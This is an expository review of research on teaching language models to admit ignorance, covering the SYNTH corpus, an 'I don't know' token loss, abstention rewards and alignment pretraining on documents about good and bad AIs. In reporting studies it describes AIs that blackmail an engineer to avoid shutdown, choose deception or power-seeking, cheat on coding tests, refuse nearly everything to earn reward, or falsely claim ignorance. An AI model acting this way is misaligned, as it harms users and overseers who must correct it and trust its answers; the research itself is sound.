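The most ambitious attempt is SYNTH, a corpus of nearly 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The French company PleIAs and several European universities describe it in *It's All Training* (2026). They intend it to replace pretraining, midtraining and post-training with a single stage. Models trained on it learn only by predicting the next token, as base models do, but most of their training text is questions, reasoning and answers, so they behave like assistants without any post-training. The usual distinction between base model and assistant therefore doesn't quite apply to them.

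To make the corpus, the developers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write examples, then used these to train two models, one to write questions and the other to write reasoning and answers. The question model starts from a passage, and the developers turn each passage into about 100 training examples. They randomly choose each question's type, difficulty, intended reader, language and the kind of result it should have. The table gives the probability of each kind of result. The paper names the four kinds without defining them, so the table's examples, which are for a passage on the Suez Canal, are guesses at what each kind covers.

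| Kind of result | Share | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80% | When did the canal open? |
| Negative | 10% | Who was the youngest person to dig it? |
| Absurd | 5% | Why did the Romans ban steamships from it? |
| Ambiguous | 5% | When did the canal close? (It closed more than once.) |

The last three kinds make up the 20% of examples whose reply is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The developers included them because otherwise every question would have a confident answer in its source passage, and the model would learn to always answer.

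Famous and obscure subjects get the same share of refusals, because the kind of result doesn't depend on the article. SYNTH shares this even spread with the corpus in the birthday example, which taught the model nothing about its own gaps, but differs in being a closed world. If the passage doesn't say who the youngest digger was, probably no other text in the corpus does either, so the model lacks the answer when the reply says it is missing. On the web, another page might supply it. This advantage applies only to the negative questions, since absurd and ambiguous ones are faulty whatever the model knows.

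The answer writer receives the question, its passage, and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection. Before answering, it writes a reasoning trace in a compact shorthand, with symbols for logical steps, for checking a result, and for marking a claim as certain or uncertain. The traces also contain numbers that imitate entropy, a measure of how widely a model's probability is spread. The developers call these numbers simulated, and nobody measured them on the model being trained. The certainty symbols have a similar weakness, because the answer writer chose them with the passage available, while the trained model will have to answer from memory. To use the symbols honestly, the trained model must learn to connect them to its own knowledge.

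### Which names the models decline

The developers trained models of four sizes. Monad has 56 million parameters, and two versions of Baguettotron have about 350 million and 600 million. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 1 billion of its 13 billion parameters for each token. It was trained on 50 billion tokens, less than two-thirds of the corpus.

The developers tested what the models do outside their knowledge by asking "What do you know about" followed by a name. They used 500 subjects from the source articles and 600 from Wikipedia articles they had left out, choosing the second group to match the first in page views and the share of subjects who were people. One language model labelled each reply as an attempt or an abstention. Another split the replies into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Precision is the share of supported claims among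 those the article either supports or contradicts.

The comparison model is OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with a similar number of active parameters. The Allen Institute for AI trained it on about 5 trillion tokens, mostly web text. The table gives precision for attempted answers only.

| Model | Subjects | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH mixture-of-experts | In the source articles | 20% | 82% |
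| SYNTH mixture-of-experts | Left out | 67% | 62% |
| SYNTH mixture-of-experts | Left out, title never in the corpus | 74% | 55% |
| OLMoE | In the source articles | 1% | 83% |
| OLMoE | Left out | 7% | 81% |
| OLMoE | Left out, title never in SYNTH | 12% | 78% |

The SYNTH model declined 20% of the questions when it had an article to draw on and 67% when it had none. If it had only learned to decline a fifth of all questions, the rate would have been the same in both groups. The question was worded the same way each time apart from the name, so the model must have used something about the name. It may have developed a signal for unfamiliar names like the one in Gemma 2, though nobody has looked inside the SYNTH models for it. A memorised response is unlikely, because the wording of the test question doesn't appear in a sample of 5,000 SYNTH questions.

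The contrast with OLMoE is weaker evidence. OLMoE probably learned about many of these subjects from the web, as its 81% precision suggests, so it had less reason to decline. *It's All Training* notes that this result is to be expected. The tested version of OLMoE had also been instruction-tuned, which may have made it more likely to answer. A fair comparison would use only names that neither model had learned about.

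In its attempted answers about the 600 left-out subjects, the SYNTH model made 596 claims that Wikipedia contradicts, about a quarter of OLMoE's 2,459. But it also made only 960 supported claims, about an eleventh of OLMoE's 10,581.

The SYNTH model also still invents many facts. It attempted an answer for a third of the left-out subjects, and nearly two in five of the checkable claims in those answers were false. Even the 401 replies that counted as abstentions contained 299 false claims. When the developers searched for refusal phrases instead of using the labelling model, the results differed for about a tenth of the replies. Most of these were invented answers with a stray disclaimer, which a phrase search would wrongly count as honest.

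The 20% abstention rate on subjects from the source articles is harder to judge. Some of these abstentions may be needless, but the model had seen only part of the corpus and may not have learned every article. One could test this by asking about the same subjects in other words and checking whether the model produces the facts.

### Certainty marks and factual precision

The developers also tested whether the certainty symbols carry information. They labeled each reasoning trace confident or uncertain, depending on which kind of symbol appeared more often, and compared the answers that followed.

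| Model | Claims supported after confident traces | After uncertain traces |
|---|---|---|
| Monad, 56 million | 17% | 17% |
| Baguettotron, 350 million | 35% | 25% |
| Baguettotron, 600 million | 44% | 40% |
| Mixture-of-experts | 50% | 41% |

The symbols predict accuracy to some extent in the three larger models and not at all in the smallest. *It's All Training* reports the clearest separation in the larger models, but the 350-million-parameter model has the biggest gap and the 600-million one the smallest of the three. We can't infer much about the effect of size from four models, beyond the symbols' failure to predict accuracy at 56 million parameters.

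All four models also made fewer claims after uncertain traces. The number fell by about 15% to 20% in the larger models, and from 11.7 to 10.6 claims per subject in Monad. Monad had therefore learned to write less when its trace was full of uncertainty symbols, even though those symbols did not mark the subjects it knew less about. We would expect this from a model that copies the form of caution, because uncertainty symbols and short answers appear together in the training text.

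The percentages are out of all claims, roughly half of which Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. A lower score can therefore mean more false claims, vaguer claims, or more statements about the model itself. About 6% of all claims came from the opening words of refusals, and most of these counted as inconclusive. The developers think this slightly narrows the gaps, but it would widen them if refusals mostly follow uncertain traces.

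The symbols also appear in the reasoning but not in the answer, so a reader who sees only the answer gets no warning unless the model puts the symbols into words. The developers did not measure how often this happens. There is modest evidence that the models can mark their own uncertainty, but little evidence that this uncertainty reaches the reader.

### The comparison that is missing

The developers believe that the 20% of examples with refusals, corrections and hedges help cause the SYNTH model to decline unfamiliar names, and they attribute the models' factual precision partly to these examples. But they have not isolated the effect, because they did not train a model without the examples in either the main experiments or the additional ones in the appendices.

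In the closest experiment, the developers retrained the 600-million-parameter model on the same questions and answers without the reasoning traces. Its score rose from 24.0% to 25.3% on TriviaQA but fell from 42.6% to 33.5% on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. The score also fell by 10 points on NuclearQA, a test of reasoning about nuclear science, but rose by 3.9 points on ConflictQA, where the model has to work from a supplied text.

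The TruthfulQA result may not be due to the certainty symbols, because the experiment removed them together with the logical steps and the checks, and any of these could help a model reject a myth. There was only one run of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance. TruthfulQA measures whether answers are true, and there are no reported results on how often the model abstained or how well its confidence matched its accuracy.

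The developers also trained models of the same size and design on English Wikipedia and on educational PDF documents. Even after instruction tuning, these models scored 10.2% and 13.5% on open questions, compared with 24.3% for the SYNTH model. The texts differ from SYNTH in nearly every respect, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hedged questions. The developers give no abstention rates for these models.

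Several other features of SYNTH could make its models decline to answer. Certainty symbols appear throughout the corpus, not only in the 20%. In some exercises, the model answers from supplied passages, which may teach it to notice missing information. SYNTH also rephrases each passage about 100 times, so few of its facts appear only once, and the theory of hallucination therefore gives a low minimum error rate for questions like those in the corpus. This repetition may also make names from outside the corpus stand out more.

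The developers could do much to settle the question by retraining the model with the 20% replaced by ordinary questions, keeping everything else the same, and repeating the test on the 600 left-out subjects. Pretraining the 600-million-parameter model took 843 processor-hours, so the new run would need little compute compared with most pretraining experiments. If the new model answered nearly every question, the hedged examples would be the likely cause of the abstentions. If it still declined to answer for half of the unfamiliar names, the cause would have to be something else in the corpus.

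### Defaults on unfamiliar questions

Earlier work on fine-tuning gives a reason to expect that the hedged examples matter. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that when models are asked questions beyond their knowledge, their wrong answers resemble the replies attached to unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data. Changing those replies changed how the models answered new unfamiliar questions, and could lead them to say "I don't know". The experiments used TriviaQA and MMLU, with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The models are old, but the mechanism follows from the training loss and doesn't depend on them.

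Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model has no information about, and the right letter is C for 400 of them. With no useful way to distinguish these questions, the model can do no better than give C a probability of 0.4 on all of them. C then becomes its most likely answer to any new question that is just as unfamiliar. If the trainers replace all 1,000 replies with "I don't know", the model answers the new question with "I don't know" instead. Questions that the model can answer are largely unaffected, because it has better information about them than the average reply provides.

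The same reasoning applies to pretraining, though Kang and colleagues tested only later stages. On the web, a question about an obscure person mostly comes with a specific answer, so a model trained on it defaults to a specific answer of the right kind, such as an invented date. In SYNTH, repetition makes the ordinary questions familiar. The questions that remain unpredictable are disproportionately ones without an answer, and the replies to them are refusals. A model trained on SYNTH should therefore learn to decline whatever it can't recognise. This explanation fits the 67% well, but it is untested without the missing run.

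Post-training can also shift a model's default away from abstaining. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) examined reinforcement learning in which a model sometimes gets a reward for an answer it made up. After one such reward, the models chose "None of the above" less often in a multiple-choice version of the same question. This is a problem for any attempt to establish honesty in pretraining and keep it through later stages.

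### A token for "I don't know"

One can also change the training loss instead of the text. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a new token to a model's vocabulary with the meaning "I don't know", or IDK. They then continued pretraining on ordinary text from the Pile. Whenever the model's top prediction was wrong, they moved part of the target from the correct token to the new one. With $\hat{p}$ for the model's probabilities, the loss on a wrongly predicted token is

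$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}} = -(1-\lambda)\log \hat{p}(\text{correct}) - \lambda \log \hat{p}(\text{IDK}),$$

where the uncertainty factor $\lambda$ depends on how far the correct token was behind the favourite:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\hat{p}(\text{correct})}{\max_i \hat{p}(i)}\right).$$

When the model gives the correct token the highest probability, $\lambda$ is zero and the loss is the usual one plus a penalty of $-\log(1-\hat{p}(\text{IDK}))$ for any probability on the new token. The penalty discourages the model from using the new token when its top prediction is correct.

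Take the sentence "Paris is the capital of", where the next word in the text is "France". The probabilities here are invented.

| Probability of "France" | Probability of "Germany" | $\lambda$ | Target for "France" | Target for IDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The correct word always keeps at least half of the target probability, so the model still learns the fact. But the IDK token can become the most likely output where many different words could follow. After "She was born in the village of", any given village name is rarely correct, while the IDK token can receive up to half of the target probability every time the model is wrong.

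This method avoids the main difficulty with human admissions of ignorance, because its signal comes from the model's own mistakes and doesn't depend on any writer having admitted not knowing something. But the uncertainty factor $\lambda$ measures the size of a mistake more than the model's uncertainty. It is largest when the model is confident and wrong. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the twelve months of the year, the correct month is as likely as any other, so $\lambda$ is zero even though the model is uncertain. The factor also applies to every word of the text, including places where the model only failed to guess that the writer would use "large" instead of "big".

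Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a base model from 2023, in this way on a billion tokens and asked it to complete factual sentences. They reported precision (the share of attempted answers that were right) and recall (the share of all questions the model answered correctly). The columns for wrong answers and IDK are calculated from those two figures.

| Test | Right before | Right after | Wrong after | IDK after | Precision after |
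|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.0% | 52.0% | 19.7% | 28.3% | 72.5% |
| Google-RE (facts about people) | 48.1% | 40.6% | 16.5% | 42.9% | 71.1% |
| PopQA (includes many obscure subjects) | 35.5% | 20.5% | 5.7% | 73.8% | 78.1% |

On TriviaQA, the method removed more than half of the wrong answers without reducing the number of right ones. On PopQA, it cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 5.7%, but right answers also fell by 15 percentage points, a loss of over two-fifths. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

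Unlike SYNTH, the study includes a control for the extra text. When the researchers trained the same model on the Pile with the ordinary loss, precision and recall hardly moved, so the change came from the new objective. Sampling several answers from the original model, grouping them by meaning, and declining when no group has a majority gives 68.5% precision and 52.5% recall on TriviaQA. Mistral's own distribution therefore already contained most of the information that the token conveys, and the training made it available in a single output.

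Recall rose steadily with model size, while precision rose only slightly. In Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, recall collapsed, meaning the models output the token even for facts they could have given. The researchers started from finished models partly because of cost and partly because the uncertainty factor depends on a model that already predicts text well. It is therefore unknown whether the method would work from the beginning of pretraining, when nearly every prediction is wrong.

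### How much abstention data it takes

A corpus writer also has to choose what share of the text admits uncertainty, and SYNTH has only been built with one share. The clearest evidence on varying it comes from post-training. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 150 facts about invented natural disasters of the 2030s. They trained it first on synthetic news articles and then on pairs of better and worse replies. Some pairs used questions with no available answer, about unknown events or very specific details such as the exact temperature during a hurricane, and the better reply declined to answer.

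When the researchers raised the share of such pairs from 10% to 50%, the abstention rate rose by nearly 53% and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 6.2%. These are probably percentage points rather than relative changes. The researchers don't specify, but elsewhere in the paper they use the percent sign for differences in points. If so, abstention rose more than eight times as much as accuracy fell. The abstention rates they report for models with 150 inserted facts are all multiples of one-seventieth, so the test probably had only about 70 questions, each worth 1.4 points.

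Another result from the same study is more relevant to pretraining. The original Llama model declined 83% of the unanswerable questions. After next-token training on the news articles alone, without any preference pairs, it declined 1.4%. The articles were fluent, confident accounts of events, totaling about 100,000 words. The model trained on them for ten rounds, far more than a pretraining document usually gets, and almost any narrow training might have damaged its habits as an assistant. Still, the argument about defaults predicts this kind of change, because the only text about such events gave definite answers.

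How abstention data is interleaved with other training data also matters. Zheng and colleagues combined their pairs with a general preference dataset. When they alternated between the two at every training step, the model declined 2.9% of unanswerable questions. When they switched only every hundred steps or so, it declined 83%, but its accuracy on answerable questions was 78% instead of 90%. They suspect that mixing at every step dilutes the abstention signal. If something similar happens in pretraining, admissions of ignorance scattered thinly through a web corpus may have less effect than their number suggests, and less than the same admissions might have in one late block.

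Other studies show even less regular responses. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents, which look for information before they answer, with different shares of unanswerable questions. With supervised fine-tuning alone, refusal rates stayed at 10% to 13%. With reinforcement learning from scratch, adding unanswerable questions could lead the agent to refuse 52.2% of the time, apparently because refusing was easier, while agents that had been fine-tuned first kept answering the unanswerable questions. A fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing raised the refusal rate to 99.9%. The reward didn't depend on whether the agent could have answered, so refusing was the safest way to earn a reward.

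*AbstentionOPSD* (2026), by contrast, reports that ten training steps on one unlabelled example were enough to change when three Qwen3 reasoning models abstain. The models often wrote in their reasoning that a problem lacked a necessary number, such as the opening rate of a phone call, but then assumed a value and gave an exact answer. An instruction to abstain already recovered part of the missing behaviour, so the single example seems to have brought out an ability the models had. In post-trained models like these, the amount of abstention data may not predict its effect well. A base model that has never learned to connect uncertainty with declining to answer would presumably need more data.

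### Abstention data in K2-Horizon

Developers of large models have begun to write abstention data, but they tend to use it after pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. About 10 trillion tokens of their pretraining text are synthetic. The developers used the abstention data after midtraining, in reinforcement learning for the largest model.

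The researchers build the data in three steps. They collect passages from openly licensed public sources, and a language model writes six factual questions about each passage, with answers and supporting quotations. Automatic checks then remove questions that are unclear, give away the answer or lack support in the passage. Finally, a language model reviews each remaining question. It keeps the answer if the fact is general or clearly dated, and replaces it with "IDK" if the fact depends on a particular record, product version, jurisdiction or moment. For example, it would replace the calorie count of a branded snack with "IDK" but keep the year of a treaty.

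The reviewer's decision depends on the question, not on what K2-Horizon has learned, but the reward in reinforcement learning does depend on what the model knows.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | "IDK" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a reference answer | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Labelled "IDK" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When a question is certain to have a reference answer, answering raises the model's expected reward if its chance of being right is above 25%. This standard is lenient, equivalent to an open rubric that subtracts a third of a point for a wrong answer. If there is a one-in-five chance that the reviewer labelled the question "IDK", the threshold rises to 50%. The reward therefore favours deciding whether to answer based on both the model's confidence and the kind of question.

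The second row of the table could also teach a model to claim ignorance falsely. A model that has learned the snack's calorie count gets no reward for stating it and full reward for "IDK". The developers' reason is that such facts change, so a remembered figure may be out of date. But an honest reply would give the figure and say that it may have changed, and a reward with only two acceptable outputs doesn't allow for that.

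The abstention questions came from this process and from a dataset by Nvidia. They made up about a quarter of the 15,000 prompts used to train one of five specialised versions of the model. Another quarter were answerable factual questions, and the rest tested how well the model follows instructions. The developers then combined the weights of the five versions. They measured the results on Omniscience, a test of factual recall that also scores how well a model avoids hallucinating (higher is better).

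| Version | Accuracy | Score for avoiding hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| After midtraining | 23.5 | 15.1 |
| Specialised version trained to abstain | 23.8 | 20.8 |
| All five versions combined | 24.5 | 34.9 |

The specialised version hallucinated less without losing accuracy. More than two-thirds of the total improvement appeared only after the developers combined it with four versions trained for search, office work, tool use and scientific reasoning, and the cause of that further gain is unclear. The first 5.7 points are also hard to attribute to the abstention questions, because half the prompts in that run had nothing to do with abstention and the developers report no version trained without those questions.

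## Training on text that describes honest AI systems

SYNTH teaches a model to decline by giving it examples of declining. Developers could also add text about AI systems that behave honestly. When a base model continues a reply by "an AI assistant", it can draw on what it has learned about AI from news reports, novels and research papers. If a corpus contains thousands of articles about chatbots that invent court cases and never admit ignorance, a model trained on it may predict that the assistant in a transcript will invent a court case too, even if it has never seen a transcript in which one does.

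### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this worry in general form in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Turner suggested that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about powerful models' bad goals makes it more likely to adopt such goals. The mechanism would be out-of-context learning, in which a model picks up a claim from one document and acts on it in an unrelated setting. Turner asked researchers to measure the effect in existing models and then compare remedies on a small scale. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner says the hypothesis is still "pretty hypothetical".

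In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project argues that one more story about AI would make very little difference, since models already learn from thousands of stories about good and bad AIs and millions about good and bad people. If experiments did show a serious effect, the group would want developers to clean the training data rather than ask people to stop writing about AI. The argument is fair for single stories, but all such text together could still have a large effect.

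### Adding documents about good and bad AIs

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model learned from ordinary text. For another, they used a list of terms to remove most documents about AI, about 9% of the corpus. For the other two, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text. One model's documents described AIs that behave badly, and the other's described AIs that behave well. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages.

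Tice and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read essays, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety and write 4,174 questions. Each question puts an AI in a difficult situation and offers two actions. The misaligned action would help the AI gain resources, avoid being shut down or get its way by deception. For each of the 2,671 questions based on essays and podcasts, other language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents take the form of news articles, research papers, lectures or science fiction, and explain why the AI chose one action over the other. The models wrote no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, so these test whether the effect of training on the documents extends to new situations.

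The misalignment score is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action, averaged over four question formats and both orders of the options. After testing the base models, Tice and colleagues gave them all the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The last column of the table shows the results when the prompt described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

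| Text about AI in the corpus | Base model, questions with documents | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, questions with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned AIs added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Random choice would give 50%, so the ordinary base model had little preference, and the model trained with documents about misaligned AIs had none. The documents about aligned AIs created a strong preference for the aligned action, which extended to the textbook questions. However, when Tice and colleagues added the documents about misaligned AIs only in the last billion tokens of training, the base model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time.

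The benefit of the aligned documents survived post-training, but another result doesn't fit the hypothesis well. After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining scored better than the one trained on ordinary text (21% compared with 34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to correct later, as in the experiment that added text from 4chan. Models given the misaligned documents late scored worse, at about 42%.

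A model can also get a low score without synthetic documents. Olmo 2 7B, a more capable open model released before the documents existed, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time with the same prompt.

With the aligned documents, average accuracy on seven capability tests fell moderately, from 49% to 45%, or to 47% if the documents came late in training. The largest drops were on everyday physical reasoning (66% to 55%) and easy science questions (85% to 74%), while scores on two tests of factual knowledge fell by only one or two points. With one training run per condition, some of these differences could be due to chance. None of the tests measured calibration.

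### What the questions test about honesty

Most of the questions are about power, deception and oversight, but a few of the published examples concern uncertainty. In one, an AI has noticed that it earns more reward by sounding confident when it is unsure, and the aligned choice is to express its uncertainty and alert researchers. In another, an AI has to assess the safety of a situation unlike anything in its training data, and should admit that past patterns may not apply. In a third, an AI that manages critical infrastructure is less certain of a decision than its rules require, and should leave the decision to people.

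These three examples quote the textbook, so probably no documents were written about them, although a caption lists them with the other set. The low score on the textbook questions is therefore mildly encouraging. But Tice and colleagues report scores for each set as a whole, and three examples don't show how the models did on questions about uncertainty.

The question format is a more serious limitation, because each question states that the model is uncertain and asks only what it should do. A model asked for an obscure person's birthday has to recognise its own uncertainty first, so it could choose the honest option in all three examples and still invent the date. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could compare how often each model invents an answer, without any new pretraining.

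### From multiple choice to conduct

A commenter in the online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that much of the effect came from how closely the documents resembled the test questions. Tice and colleagues concede that this may be the main reason these documents worked better than two sets of fictional stories about good AIs, which were less like the questions. They chose simple questions because models of this size can't carry out long tasks.

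They also checked that the questions measure what they should. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This shows that the right answers are obvious to a strong model, but not that a model's answers predict its behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful advice is known to cause bad behaviour in other settings, and models fine-tuned this way scored much worse on the questions, which is better evidence that the answers track behaviour.

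In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested conduct more directly, using three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. OpenAI trained one on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AIs, one on the same number about misaligned AIs, and one on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

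On the multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked as expected, though with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues had found. The difference largely disappeared in chat. One chat test is directly relevant to honesty. The model continues real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tend to elicit deception, and another model checks its reasoning for signs of deception. On this and most of the other chat tests, the versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly, and at least as well as the version trained on neither. In agent tests, such as programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

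OpenAI suggests that the documents may help by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly. That would also explain why misaligned documents improved Tice and colleagues' post-trained model. It weakens the case for the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a model imitates the AIs it has read about. However, OpenAI tested only one kind of document, in a fairly small amount and late in training.

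Anthropic reports better results with its own documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how the company thinks Claude should think and behave, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In a test where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations, so similarity to the test can't explain the whole effect. Anthropic says it has applied the post's techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The post does not report whether the techniques affect calibration or how often Claude admits that it doesn't know a fact.

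### Proposals for honesty

Tice and colleagues recommend that developers add examples of well-behaved AIs to pretraining data. Developers could extend this to honesty by writing documents in which an AI admits what it doesn't know. For example, a news feature might describe an assistant that was asked for a village schoolteacher's birthday and replied that it had no record of the date. The feature would also explain why the assistant didn't guess.

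Two findings by Kutasov and colleagues support this idea. The first is that training works better when the assistant's replies give reasons. Fine-tuning a model on conversations in which an assistant passes up a chance to act unethically reduced the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when they generated the assistant's replies with an instruction to reason carefully, be transparent and openly acknowledge uncertainty about the right course of action. This uncertainty was about what to do, not about facts.

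Models also learned the constitution's content better from documents about it than from conversations with the same information, and they hallucinated less about it. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when a model trains on an assistant's answers about unfamiliar facts, it may learn that the assistant makes things up. Their explanation agrees with the earlier finding that training on confident replies to unfamiliar questions teaches a model to guess.

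The wording of these documents also matters. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can fail to learn negations in such documents. "The assistant did not invent a date" could therefore be less effective than "the assistant replied that it had no record of the date".

Tice and colleagues also propose adding the documents late in training, which lets developers try different versions without repeating a whole pretraining run. When measured after post-training, adding half a billion tokens of aligned documents at the end worked about as well as spreading ten times as many throughout. With no system prompt, the misalignment scores were 15% and 13%, respectively.

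Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, argue for introducing an assistant's values early in pretraining. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the documents. A language model wrote the comments to express the values in a constitution, and a marker for the assistant preceded each one. They gave the trained models two-option dilemmas, such as whether to report fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and used the models' choices to rank 16 values. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest for models trained with the comments from the start. Learning and creativity ranked highest for models trained with the comments only at the end, as they did for models trained without them.

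The two studies used different documents and tests, so they don't settle the question of timing. Early insertion may matter more for general values, and late insertion may be enough for specific situations. Minder and colleagues themselves found that late comments were enough to make a model resist attempts to trick it into harmful replies. Admitting ignorance of a fact could belong to either group. Waiting also lets developers test which facts the model has learned before writing documents to match.

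Another proposal is to label text by source or reliability. A commenter on Turner's post suggested testing conditional pretraining, the labelling method that Korbak and colleagues had used for offensive text. For honesty, the labels could distinguish reference works from casual guesses, or real reports about AI from fiction. Labels could also answer the objection in *Alignment pretraining could backfire* that capable models will recognise the synthetic documents as fabricated and come to mistrust the people who made them. In reply, a commenter recommends telling the model that the stories are synthetic.

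It is unclear how much a document's reliability affects what models learn from it. In the work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues cited in the objection, base models learned to judge the quality of documents, but in the 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues cited in the reply, the reliability of the source made little difference to what models learned from synthetic documents. If the second result holds generally, labels would do little harm to the method but might also do little to make models more careful about unreliable text.

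### Describing honesty without practising it

A model could learn to describe honest behaviour without adopting it. Baines and colleagues found a clear case of this using an invented charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. They repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the charter. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time, yet in conversation it described and endorsed the rules about as well as before.

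Kutasov and colleagues considered the same risk, but among their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. The models still gave different answers about Claude's beliefs than about their own.

Documents seem to work best in combination with demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two Qwen models on documents that explained a set of principles, then on conversations that followed them. Harmful actions in agentic tests fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other, and neither kind of training alone came close to this. When Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples, GLM-4.5-Air followed those two only 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents.

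Honesty about knowledge presents an extra difficulty because a rule like "admit it when you don't know" depends on something inside the model, whereas a rule about ships depends on facts in the prompt. A model can also have an internal signal that it doesn't know something without being able to report it, as Gemma 2 did. A document about an honest AI can describe the right response to uncertainty, but the model would still have to connect the word "uncertain" to that signal. None of these experiments tested whether models make that connection.

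### Whether later training removes the effect

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which compares synthetic documents with question-and-answer pairs as ways to teach compassion, raises the concern that values learned in midtraining will "wash out". The evidence is mixed. The effect in Tice and colleagues' models survived post-training and another 730 million tokens of training on code and multiple-choice questions. In OpenAI's experiment, the effect mostly faded outside the multiple-choice questions. Kutasov and colleagues found that it lasted through reinforcement learning, during which their models continued to improve.

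The direction of the later training probably explains part of the difference. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. By contrast, later training often discourages honesty about uncertainty, because reward models can penalise hedges and accuracy-only grading rewards guessing. If training data with 2% conflicting examples can reverse a preference for following the charter, a modest number of rewarded guesses might also reverse a habit of admitting ignorance.

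Developers also control post-training, so they can design it to reward honesty. Minder and colleagues found that the benefits of their comments shrank when the post-training conversations didn't match the values in the comments. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* and likewise found chat fine-tuning effective at making traits robust. Documents about honest AIs are therefore more promising as preparation for post-training that rewards honesty than as protection against post-training that doesn't.

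### Hedging on every answer

Even if the habit lasts, it could be the wrong one, because a model that learns that good AIs are humble may add "I could be wrong" to every answer. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it hedges on all 100, the hedges don't help a reader choose which answers to check. If it hedges on only 50, including 35 of the 40 it got wrong, a reader who checks just those 50 will catch most of the mistakes.

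Documents that only show an AI expressing doubt would encourage the first pattern. Writers could avoid this by showing the same AI answering one question plainly and declining another, and by having it admit ignorance only about facts that the model hasn't learned.
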